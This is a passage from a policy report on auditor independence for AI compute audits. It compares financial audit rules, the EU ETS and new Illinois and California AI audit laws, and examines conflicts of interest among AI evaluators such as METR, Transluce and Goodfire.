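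This rule addresses a shortage of partners within a firm, not a shortage of firms. If a compute law copied the limits unchanged, a specialist with six partners and three developers as clients would qualify. A specialist that audited all five of Epoch's developers would exceed the client limit by one, even if it had only three partners. A compute team inside a Big Four firm would never qualify because the firm has hundreds of partners, though perhaps only two of them could read a training log. Counting the firm's qualified lead auditors for compute would make more sense.

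Replacing rotation with inspection also requires a regulator that inspects properly. The PCAOB's most serious findings are that an auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors reported such findings in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the odds that the overall fall from 2024 to 2025 was due to chance are 1 in 14,000.

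The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the SEC has replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff. The evidence is circumstantial, and audits may have improved, as they seemed to the year before. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential. A compute regulator could avoid this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped after auditors objected.

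The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in July 2026 that the agency might revisit its independence rules but would not propose changes before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). Hohl also expects the PCAOB to redesign its inspections around firms' quality-control systems. The PCAOB would still have to review individual audits at the exempt firms unless the SEC rewrites the exemption.

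### Whether rotation improves audits

Economists used confidential PCAOB records to follow US audits through partners' five-year terms. The records match each partner to a client and include hours, fees and the audit firm's own rating of the client's risk. On average, the economists found no decline in audit quality as a partner's term went on, and little sign that quality rose when a new partner took over. Audits took more hours early in a partner's term, but fees were lower, so the audit firm seems to bear much of the cost of having a new partner learn about the client.

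These results are evidence against the idea that partners lose their scepticism within five years, but weaker evidence on whether a limit is needed at all. US partners have to leave a client after five years, so the researchers couldn't observe longer tenures. Partners may also have been more careful because they knew a successor would soon read their files. The lead auditor in the earlier example, with 13 years at the same cement works, is well outside the range they studied.

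Firm rotation is more disputed. In 2011, the PCAOB's chair, James Doty, considered requiring it because inspectors kept finding auditors who showed what he called "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm". Richard Hatfield of the University of Alabama, who had studied both kinds of rotation with two colleagues, told Treasury & Risk that replacing the firm would add little beyond replacing the partner. The PCAOB later dropped the idea.

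Hatfield's view is convincing if the main danger is familiarity, since a new partner at the same firm has no long friendship with the client's managers. It is less convincing if the main danger is the firm's wish to keep the client's fees, which remains when the partner changes. The new partner may also have to tell colleagues that last year's audit was wrong. Firm rotation addresses both problems, but only if the client can find another firm.

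### How a company runs out of auditors

Consider a hypothetical European bank whose auditor, firm A, must leave after the 2027 accounts. The other three large firms all have some connection to the bank:

| Firm | Its work for the bank | Can it audit the 2028 accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Audit, up to its time limit | No |
| B | Designing a new accounting system until June 2027 | No, because the ban covers the year before |
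| C | Payroll until 2029 | Only if the contract ends before 2028 |
| D | None | Yes |

No one has broken a rule. The bank was free to buy services from B and C because A was its auditor. But EU law requires its audit committee to recommend at least two candidates for a new audit and explain which it prefers, and only D is ready to start. The bank can end C's contract early or find a smaller firm that can audit a large bank. Otherwise D will know it has no serious rival and can raise its price.

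The bank must not design a tender that shuts out smaller firms, but the FRC's figures suggest that these firms still seldom win the largest clients. The bank can keep its auditors for longer if two firms share the audit, but if both are Big Four firms, only two other Big Four firms are left for advice and for its next tender. Pairing a large firm with a smaller one would avoid this and give the smaller firm experience.

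The FRC advises companies to plan for tenders and not to buy other services from audit firms if doing so would limit their choice of auditor. Firm B could have competed for this bank's audit only if it had finished the accounting system by December 2026, a year before the first period it would audit, so the bank would have needed to think about its next auditor when it hired B for the software.

A departing audit firm may also be tempted to please the client, because it can soon sell the client services that it couldn't sell as auditor. SEC staff warn that a firm may lose its independence just by bidding for such work while it is still the auditor, since its team might give in to the client's managers to improve the firm's chances.

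An AI developer could run out of eligible auditors faster than the bank, by accident or on purpose. If only four firms could audit compute, the developer might hire one as its auditor and give each of the other three a small contract to work on its logging system. Those contracts would disqualify the three firms, and the developer could then tell the regulator that nobody was left to replace its auditor. A compute law could prevent this by requiring each developer to keep at least two other qualified firms free of disqualifying work. The developer would have to buy its engineering elsewhere, and those firms would lose the contracts.

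### Why the threat to remove a firm is weak

Until 2002 there were five large firms. In June of that year, a US jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its work for Enron. Clients had been leaving since prosecutors charged the firm in March, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but little of the firm remained by then.

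Three months after that ruling, KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors could have used the admission against the firm at trial, but they agreed to drop the charge later if KPMG paid $456 million, restricted its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. They also prosecuted individuals, including former partners.

Besides the number of firms, the two cases differ in that KPMG cooperated and its offence concerned tax advice rather than an audit. But a conviction would probably have destroyed KPMG too, leaving three large firms. A company that used one as its auditor and the other two as advisers would then have had no independent large firm to switch to for its audit.

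Removing a firm would be just as disruptive today. PwC audits 28% of the FTSE 350, or about 98 companies. If it lost its licence, they would all need a new auditor at once, more than three times the number that switched in all of 2024. For many of them, the remaining firms would have conflicts of interest or too few staff. This would punish the companies and their investors for their auditor's faults. The partners of a large firm can foresee this as well as the regulator can, so they have less reason to fear for their licence than a small firm does.

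Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator barred EY from accepting new public-interest audits for two years because of its work for Wirecard, a payments company that had collapsed in a fraud. EY kept its existing clients, so none of them had to find a new auditor quickly. But German companies already looking for an auditor had three large firms to choose from instead of four.

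A compute regulator with only three or four audit firms would find it even harder to suspend one. It could more realistically fine the firm, or bar the responsible lead auditor if the firm had someone else qualified to take over. The regulator could also make the threat of suspension credible by employing a few auditors of its own to finish a suspended firm's work while the developer looked for a replacement.

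## Independence rules in the first AI audit laws

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that train the largest AI models, but it set only a few rules on auditor independence. California followed in September with two laws about the auditors. Its independence rules are more detailed, but no California law yet requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

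### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.

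The Act has two main independence rules. Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. The AVR does not expressly ban fees that depend on results.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or set a minimum size for one. Read literally, it could bar an audit firm that keeps its reserves in a stock-market index fund from auditing any developer in the index. The ban doesn't extend to the firm's staff. If a member of the audit team owns shares in the developer, the firm must disclose the conflict in its report, but no specific rule requires it to replace that person. The firm must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might require a replacement, though the Act doesn't name any standards.

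The Act also does not restrict consulting. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether it has complied. The same firm could write a developer's framework and audit compliance with it a few months later. Article 43 of the AVR would disqualify an emissions verifier that had drafted the monitoring plan it was checking. In Illinois, an objector would have to argue that the audit was not "independent", or that the consulting contract gave the firm a financial interest in the developer.

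Safety testing could cause the same problem. The framework must cover how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Few firms can do that testing, so the firm that tested a model may also be the obvious choice to audit its developer. That firm would then judge whether its own tests met the framework.

The Act sets no limit on tenure, so the same firm and lead auditor can audit a developer every year. However, the report must list everyone who worked on the audit, carry the lead auditor's signature, and disclose the staff's conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing them. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days and can redact it only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or compliance with other laws. Outsiders may then be able to see how long one person has led the audits and which auditors used to work for the developer. The EU ETS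 does not give the public similar access to verifiers' declarations.

Another rule could make it harder to change auditors. It lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect trade secrets but leave the audit firm with fewer notes and copies. A new lead auditor would have less to learn from, and a second auditor would have less to check.

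Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The penalties apply only to developers. Illinois also has no equivalent of the accreditation bodies that inspect EU verifiers every year, so a careless auditor risks damage to its reputation but not the loss of a licence.

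### Whether the Illinois audit reaches the compute figure

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports on new models and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a developer to report its training compute. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, but it covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

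An auditor may still need the compute figure. A developer must publish a transparency report for every new frontier model, and an auditor can't tell whether one is missing without knowing which models exceed the threshold. Suppose a developer accepts that one of its models took 5 × 10^26 operations but puts another at 9.85 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, which arguably includes the compute logs for the smaller model. The developer could reply that a model below the threshold is outside the scope of the audit. Illinois may have to settle this in guidance or in court. The dispute could arise only with a developer that accepts that the Act covers it, because one that puts all its models below the threshold has no auditor.

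The definition adds compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) and other material modifications to the compute for the original training run. If a developer used 9.85 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.015 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The definition does not specify whether failed runs count.

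### California's standards for AI auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors instead of developers. It applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may offer, sell or conduct these audits. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must meet these independence standards, among others:

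- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie to the auditee that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee.
- An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit.
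- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it.

AB 1405's ban on self-review has no time limit. A firm that built a developer's chip-hour log three years ago and then left could not audit that log, though the AVR's wording might allow it. The ban also covers assessments, so it should prevent a firm from auditing its own tests of a model's safety.

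AB 1405 has gaps, though. It doesn't mention sister companies, so an objector would have to show that the relationship impaired the auditor's independence. Only the general standards would apply to an engineer who built the log while working for an outside contractor, because that engineer was never the developer's employee and the log isn't the audit firm's own work.

The 12-month gap for former employees covers fewer jobs than the European Commission's guidance, which flags any job with the client in the past year. If an engineer who ran a developer's training cluster leaves in March 2029, an audit firm can't assign that engineer to a compute audit of the developer until March 2030. A former member of the marketing team could start at once. The narrower rule is sensible in a field with few experts, because it excludes only people who might have to judge their own recent work. But after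 a year, the engineer could probably help audit a log they had designed as an employee, unless the firm treated this as a conflict under the general standard.

AB 1405 doesn't limit how many years a firm or lead auditor may keep a client. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered the bill in April 2025, its staff noted that the original wording would have stopped an auditor from auditing the same company more than once. This was unintended, and the bill's author agreed to change the wording. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may adopt further independence standards, so it could add a rotation rule without new legislation.

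AB 1405 might cover compute audits. A developer has to track its compute to know whether California's frontier AI law applies to it, so an audit of its tracking system would arguably test a process needed for compliance. California's standards probably don't govern the audits that Illinois requires, because those test compliance with Illinois law. That would leave the only compulsory audits of frontier developers under the weaker independence rules.

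### The ban on joining the auditee

As introduced in February 2025, AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of completing the audit, despite California's general law against non-compete agreements. In April, legislators also barred auditors from auditing a former employer within 12 months of leaving, whatever job they had held there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the two bans were meant "to prevent possible collusion".

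The Senate amended the bill on 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes. It replaced the ban on joining the auditee with the rule against seeking a job during the audit, and limited the other ban to people who had worked on the subject of the audit.

The legislative staff who analysed the bill gave no reason for either change. Their summary of the amendments for the Assembly lists the later start date, an exemption for accountants and the agency's new power to investigate, but omits the end of the post-audit ban. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group that opposed the bill, complained that AI auditing lacked standards and resources but didn't mention the ban. The reason for ending the ban is therefore not public.

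An auditor can sign a report on Friday and start discussing a job with the developer on Monday. The remaining rule forbids job negotiations during the audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired could still go easy on the developer without negotiating.

People who work on AI policy sometimes move to AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists 12 co-authors and five advisers. By the time it was published, one co-author had joined Anthropic and one adviser had joined OpenAI. Neither was an auditor, and nothing suggests that their plans affected the report, but compute auditors would have skills that developers want even more.

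A ban on working for a developer after auditing it would restrict auditors more in a small field. Someone who audited all five of Epoch's developers in a year couldn't work for any of them the next year, and some engineers might refuse audit work on those terms. But the ban would keep those who accepted it in auditing longer. A narrower version could apply only to lead auditors and independent reviewers, whose decisions matter most to the developer.

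### Accountants and the registry

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's standards, which include California's accountancy law and the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The exemption covers a firm's employees when they act within the scope of its permit, so it may extend to an AI engineer at a Big Four firm. A specialist audit firm competing for the same job would have to follow AB 1405's own standards.

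The registry agency must refer any violation by an accountant to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The board opposed an earlier version of the bill, partly because it feared overlapping oversight. The exemption reduces the overlap but also means two regulators could interpret independence differently.

Registration under AB 1405 requires much less than accreditation in the EU ETS. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, standard procedure and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. Auditors don't have to list their clients or owners, or reveal how much of their income comes from each client. After an audit, the auditor gives the auditee a signed statement that the auditor followed the law, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone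 to publish the statement.

The agency will rely partly on complaints to find misconduct. Anyone can file one, and an audit firm may not stop its employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem.

Registry fees could also keep small firms out. The agency estimates that the registry will cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and it may charge auditors fees to cover reasonable costs. If 100 firms registered and their fees had to cover the lower estimate, each would pay $50,000 a year. That would be a much heavier burden for a compute specialist with four employees than for Deloitte.

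### Verification organisations under SB 813

California's other new law lets the state designate AI auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so future auditees will help shape the rules for their auditors.

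The law already sets some minimum criteria for the agency to consider. A verification organisation may charge the assessed company market rates, but it may not accept pay that depends on the result. It should also be independent of the company in its operations and management, and free from its control. The law doesn't list financial dependence, but the agency must consider whether the organisation prevents financial relationships from influencing its judgement.

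Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting at least a year after its designation. The report must describe any changes to governance policies or sources of funding that bear on the organisation's independence. This requirement comes closer than any other in the new state laws to addressing an auditor's dependence on a large client, but its wording is loose. If a developer's share of an organisation's income rose from 30% one year to 70% the next, the organisation might argue that it had nothing to report because the source of funding hadn't changed. It may also redact trade secrets, which could include its fees. A requirement to report each client's share of income would be clearer.

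SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court may take into account an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. The final law doesn't include that presumption, so developers have less reason to seek an assessment or to shop for a lenient one.

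### When a developer can't find an outside evaluator

The Illinois Act makes no exception for a shortage of auditors. If every qualified firm has a conflict, a developer must still get an audit or risk a penalty. This encourages developers to keep some firms free of conflicts, but it also gives both developers and auditors a reason to interpret "financial interest" as narrowly as possible.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already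 been assessed. It may also skip the evaluation if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every new model or forcing developers to hire unqualified evaluators. But a developer that wants to avoid an outside evaluation could offer a low fee or unattractive secrecy terms so that no suitable evaluator applies. The developer also decides how much the missing evaluation matters. The EU ETS is stricter because the authority, not the operator, decides what to assume when verification fails.

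The code's exception concerns evaluations of a model's risks, not compute audits. A law could account for the extra uncertainty in an unaudited compute figure by requiring the developer to add a set percentage to it. If the addition were 5%, a figure of 9.85 × 10^25 operations would become about 1.03 × 10^26, which would give the developer a good reason to find an auditor.

### How the state laws compare with the EU ETS

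California may soon make AI audits compulsory. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, introduced the ASSURE Act (2026) on 7 December 2026. The bill would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If the ASSURE Act passes, AB 1405's independence standards would probably apply to its audits from 2029, because those audits would test compliance with Californian law.

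The enacted laws compare with the EU ETS as follows:

| Safeguard | EU ETS | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit | Yes, every year | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Consultancy | Ban on helping with monitoring and reporting | No specific rule | Ban on auditing one's own work, with no time limit | No specific rule; the agency sets conflict criteria |
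| Rotation | Lead auditor leaves after five years at a factory | None | None, but the agency could add it | None |
| Fees | Contract must allow payment for extra time | No pay that depends on results | Reasonable pay allowed; no express ban on result-based pay | Market rates allowed; no pay that depends on results |
| Declarations | Contractors sign them; the accreditation body can inspect them | Staff conflicts appear in the published report, subject to redaction | Signed statement of compliance goes to the auditee | Yearly report on relevant funding changes |
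| Cooling-off before an audit | No fixed period; guidance flags jobs in the past year | None | 12 months for people who worked on the subject | None |
| Cooling-off after an audit | None | None | None; job-seeking banned only during the audit | None |

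## How today's AI evaluators handle conflicts of interest

The new state laws will need auditors, and the most likely candidates are the organisations that already test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. They probably employ some of the few people outside the developers who could read a training log, though they don't currently audit compute. They already have to decide whether someone who owns shares in a developer, or used to work there, may assess it. Developers mostly give them access voluntarily, so the independence rules come from the evaluators themselves and from their contracts.

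### How many evaluators there are and who funds them

Brundage and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025, specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI agents, had 21 to 50. Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart had far less.

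The field seems to have grown since then. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, started with eight members. Bak-Coleman counted twelve in November 2026 (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Developers are also asking for more of evaluators' time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same month, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Apollo will have six of its staff, or 30% to 40% of its headcount a year earlier, work within OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo has probably hired since, but it would need 30 people if five developers wanted teams of that size at once.

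Several developers also use the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. If METR lost its funding or its reputation, all four developers would lose an evaluator.

Outside government, philanthropic donations and payments from developers fund most of this work, according to Brundage and colleagues. Donations let an evaluator avoid taking developers' money, but donors can also have interests in AI. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between organisations. For example, Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating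 officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

If two evaluators share donors and board members, a developer that hires both gets less independent checking than it seems to. None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people.

### Shares and previous jobs

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow much the same independence rules as financial auditors, with exceptions because experts are scarce. At least 11 of the 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo, Transluce or AVERI, the research institute that Brundage runs. These organisations would gain from a larger audit market and from rules that small specialists can meet. The authors also propose limits that would bind their own employers, so their exceptions deserve the closest scrutiny.

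As an exception, Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the company under audit, because many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies that build it and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The lead would also disclose indirect conflicts, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any equity they hold. Indirect holdings are hard to avoid because many stock indices include AI companies. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

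This may be too lenient for auditing compute, and is more lenient than the EU ETS, where a verifier must not assign anyone with a conflict of interest. Suppose the only team member who understands a developer's utilisation logs owns $2 million of the developer's shares. The lead auditor, who owns none, will probably have to accept that person's figure. Readers will learn of the conflict from the disclosure, but the person who decides whether utilisation was 38% or 40% will still have $2 million invested in the developer.

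Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, but don't say how long these should last. If a long period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, an engineer who left a developer in March could explain what the status codes in its job log mean, while the lead auditor decides which jobs to count.

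One objection is that the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better results. The reply is only partly convincing, because a front does more harm when the person behind it used to work for the auditee, and a full cooling-off period would at least rule that out. The arrangement may also be unlawful for some Californian audits from 2029, because AB 1405 bars firms from assigning certain recent employees of the auditee to the audit.

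The paper proposes requiring auditors to justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently. It also suggests public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. It would enlarge the pool of auditors by training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and no stake in a developer. This seems the most promising of its ideas for auditing compute, since people who run university computing clusters already deal with job logs and failed runs.

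### When an assessor also helps the developer

Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to maintain "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work, such as consulting. Unlike the AVR, they don't list forbidden services, so the boundary isn't always clear.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is a hard case. Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside AI models, and its staff will use them to monitor and debug training. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

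The work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But if Goodfire helped fix a training run and then judged whether the run was safe, it would be reviewing its own work. EU law would disqualify an emissions verifier for giving similar help.

Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Rules on job offers don't cover a case like this, in which the auditee might buy the whole audit firm. The owners of a small firm could gain far more from a sale than from years of audit fees, so a compute law should probably treat takeover talks like job negotiations.

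### Fee limits in a market with few clients

Brundage and colleagues advise audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, as EU law does for financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure would work for frontier AI, because there are so few clients. They suggest that the limit may have to be higher but don't propose a number.

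Arithmetic supports their doubt. A firm whose clients all pay the same fee needs at least seven of them to keep each at or below 15% of its revenue, and ten to keep each at or below 10%. If it had five frontier clients paying $2 million each, it would have to earn about $3.3 million elsewhere to meet the 15% limit, and $10 million to meet the 10% limit.

According to the paper, auditing smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work would make the fee-share limit easier for a firm to meet. But the easiest other work to find is probably consulting, and the clients may include companies the firm later has to audit. Consulting could therefore solve the fee-share problem but create a self-review problem. The firm could avoid both by auditing companies outside frontier AI, such as cloud providers, though this would take some of its few qualified people away from auditing developers.

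### The search for another way to pay

Like the Illinois Act, Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's results. They think this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in more work. In January 2026, they called for urgent research on other payment models and for progress by the end of the year.

They list several possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. The experiment in Gujarat is one of the few exceptions. But they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since both want an accurate picture of the risk.

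It makes more sense for insurers to pay for safety audits than for compute audits. An insurer loses money when a model causes harm, and its expected losses hardly change if training the model took 1.04 × 10^26 operations instead of 9.85 × 10^25, though the difference matters much more to a regulator.

Progress in 2026 seems to have been mainly proposals. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) called for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It said that AI safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations that companies produced themselves or bought from vendors they chose. This overlooks some public and unpaid work, but it suggests that no new payment model had become established.

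Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund. It describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This could get a fund started quickly, but the companies under assessment would have a lot of influence over its design. They could also still choose lenient evaluators unless someone else assigned them.

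### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The Forum's main standard is AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Brundage and colleagues write that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also rules out payment that depends on results and leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator.

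SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could contribute to biological threats, helped write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no money for others, and it discloses which in every public report. No AI developer may exercise organisational or financial control over its work. Before publication, the developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but the developer can't have a result removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it indicates whether this materially affects its conclusions.

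SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some respects. It withholds some test questions from all outside organisations and compares a model's results on them with its results on the other questions. If the model does much worse on the withheld questions, it may have trained on the others. A compute auditor has no comparable private evidence, because the developer creates all the logs.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Its rules on family and friends are also weak, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

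Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Other rules would cover parts of this case. AB 1405 would forbid the brother to negotiate the job during the audit, and California's emissions rules would rate the family tie as at least a medium conflict. The father's grant is harder to address because most audit rules cover payments from the client but not from the client's investors. That gap matters more as evaluators replace developers' fees with donations.

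In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published a stricter list in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, some of whom run evaluation organisations. It states that frontier developers should not own, govern or have "other significant commercial business" with the organisations that embed staff with them. The business condition is broader than the EU's ban on helping with monitoring and reporting because it would also cover unrelated services, but the letter doesn't define "significant". The letter sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how long an evaluator may stay.

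Both documents are voluntary, and evaluators largely judge their own compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. The non-profit could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and ask it to repeat the work, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat.

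### An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings because they need a developer's cooperation to see its next model. An evaluator funded entirely by outside donations would meet any limit on the share of its income that comes from the developer, but the developer could still end its work by refusing access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one such arrangement. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff have six weeks inside OpenAI to examine how well the company tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

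OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for conflicts of interest. The company under assessment therefore helps judge whether its assessors are independent. In the EU ETS, verifiers assess their own conflicts of interest, and in California the regulator reviews the verifier's self-assessment. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

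Transluce has secured some protections in return. It controls what its report concludes, and it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. These terms would also be useful in a compute audit, where an auditor who asked for the records of failed runs and didn't get them could at least say so publicly.

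Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating its next project with OpenAI while it writes its report on the company. This can create pressure even if neither side says anything improper.

Developers also influence when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it would make less sense for a compute figure. Nobody can exploit an error in a finished count, so the delay would mainly give the developer time to prepare its defence.

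Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access OpenAI gives assessors is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

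Compute auditors would need a developer's goodwill even more than model evaluators do. Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but only the developer and its suppliers have records of how it was trained. Unless the law guarantees access to those records, an auditor that loses the developer's trust cannot do the audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work offers some evidence on whether an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a developer and keep its access. METR has reviewed parts of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its own models. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February 2026 report, the original and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed after the original review. Readers usually can't see this when an auditor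 and its client settle a disagreement in private.

METR has also seen material that Anthropic kept from the public. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR based one analysis partly on an unredacted version of a safety document, which allowed it to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

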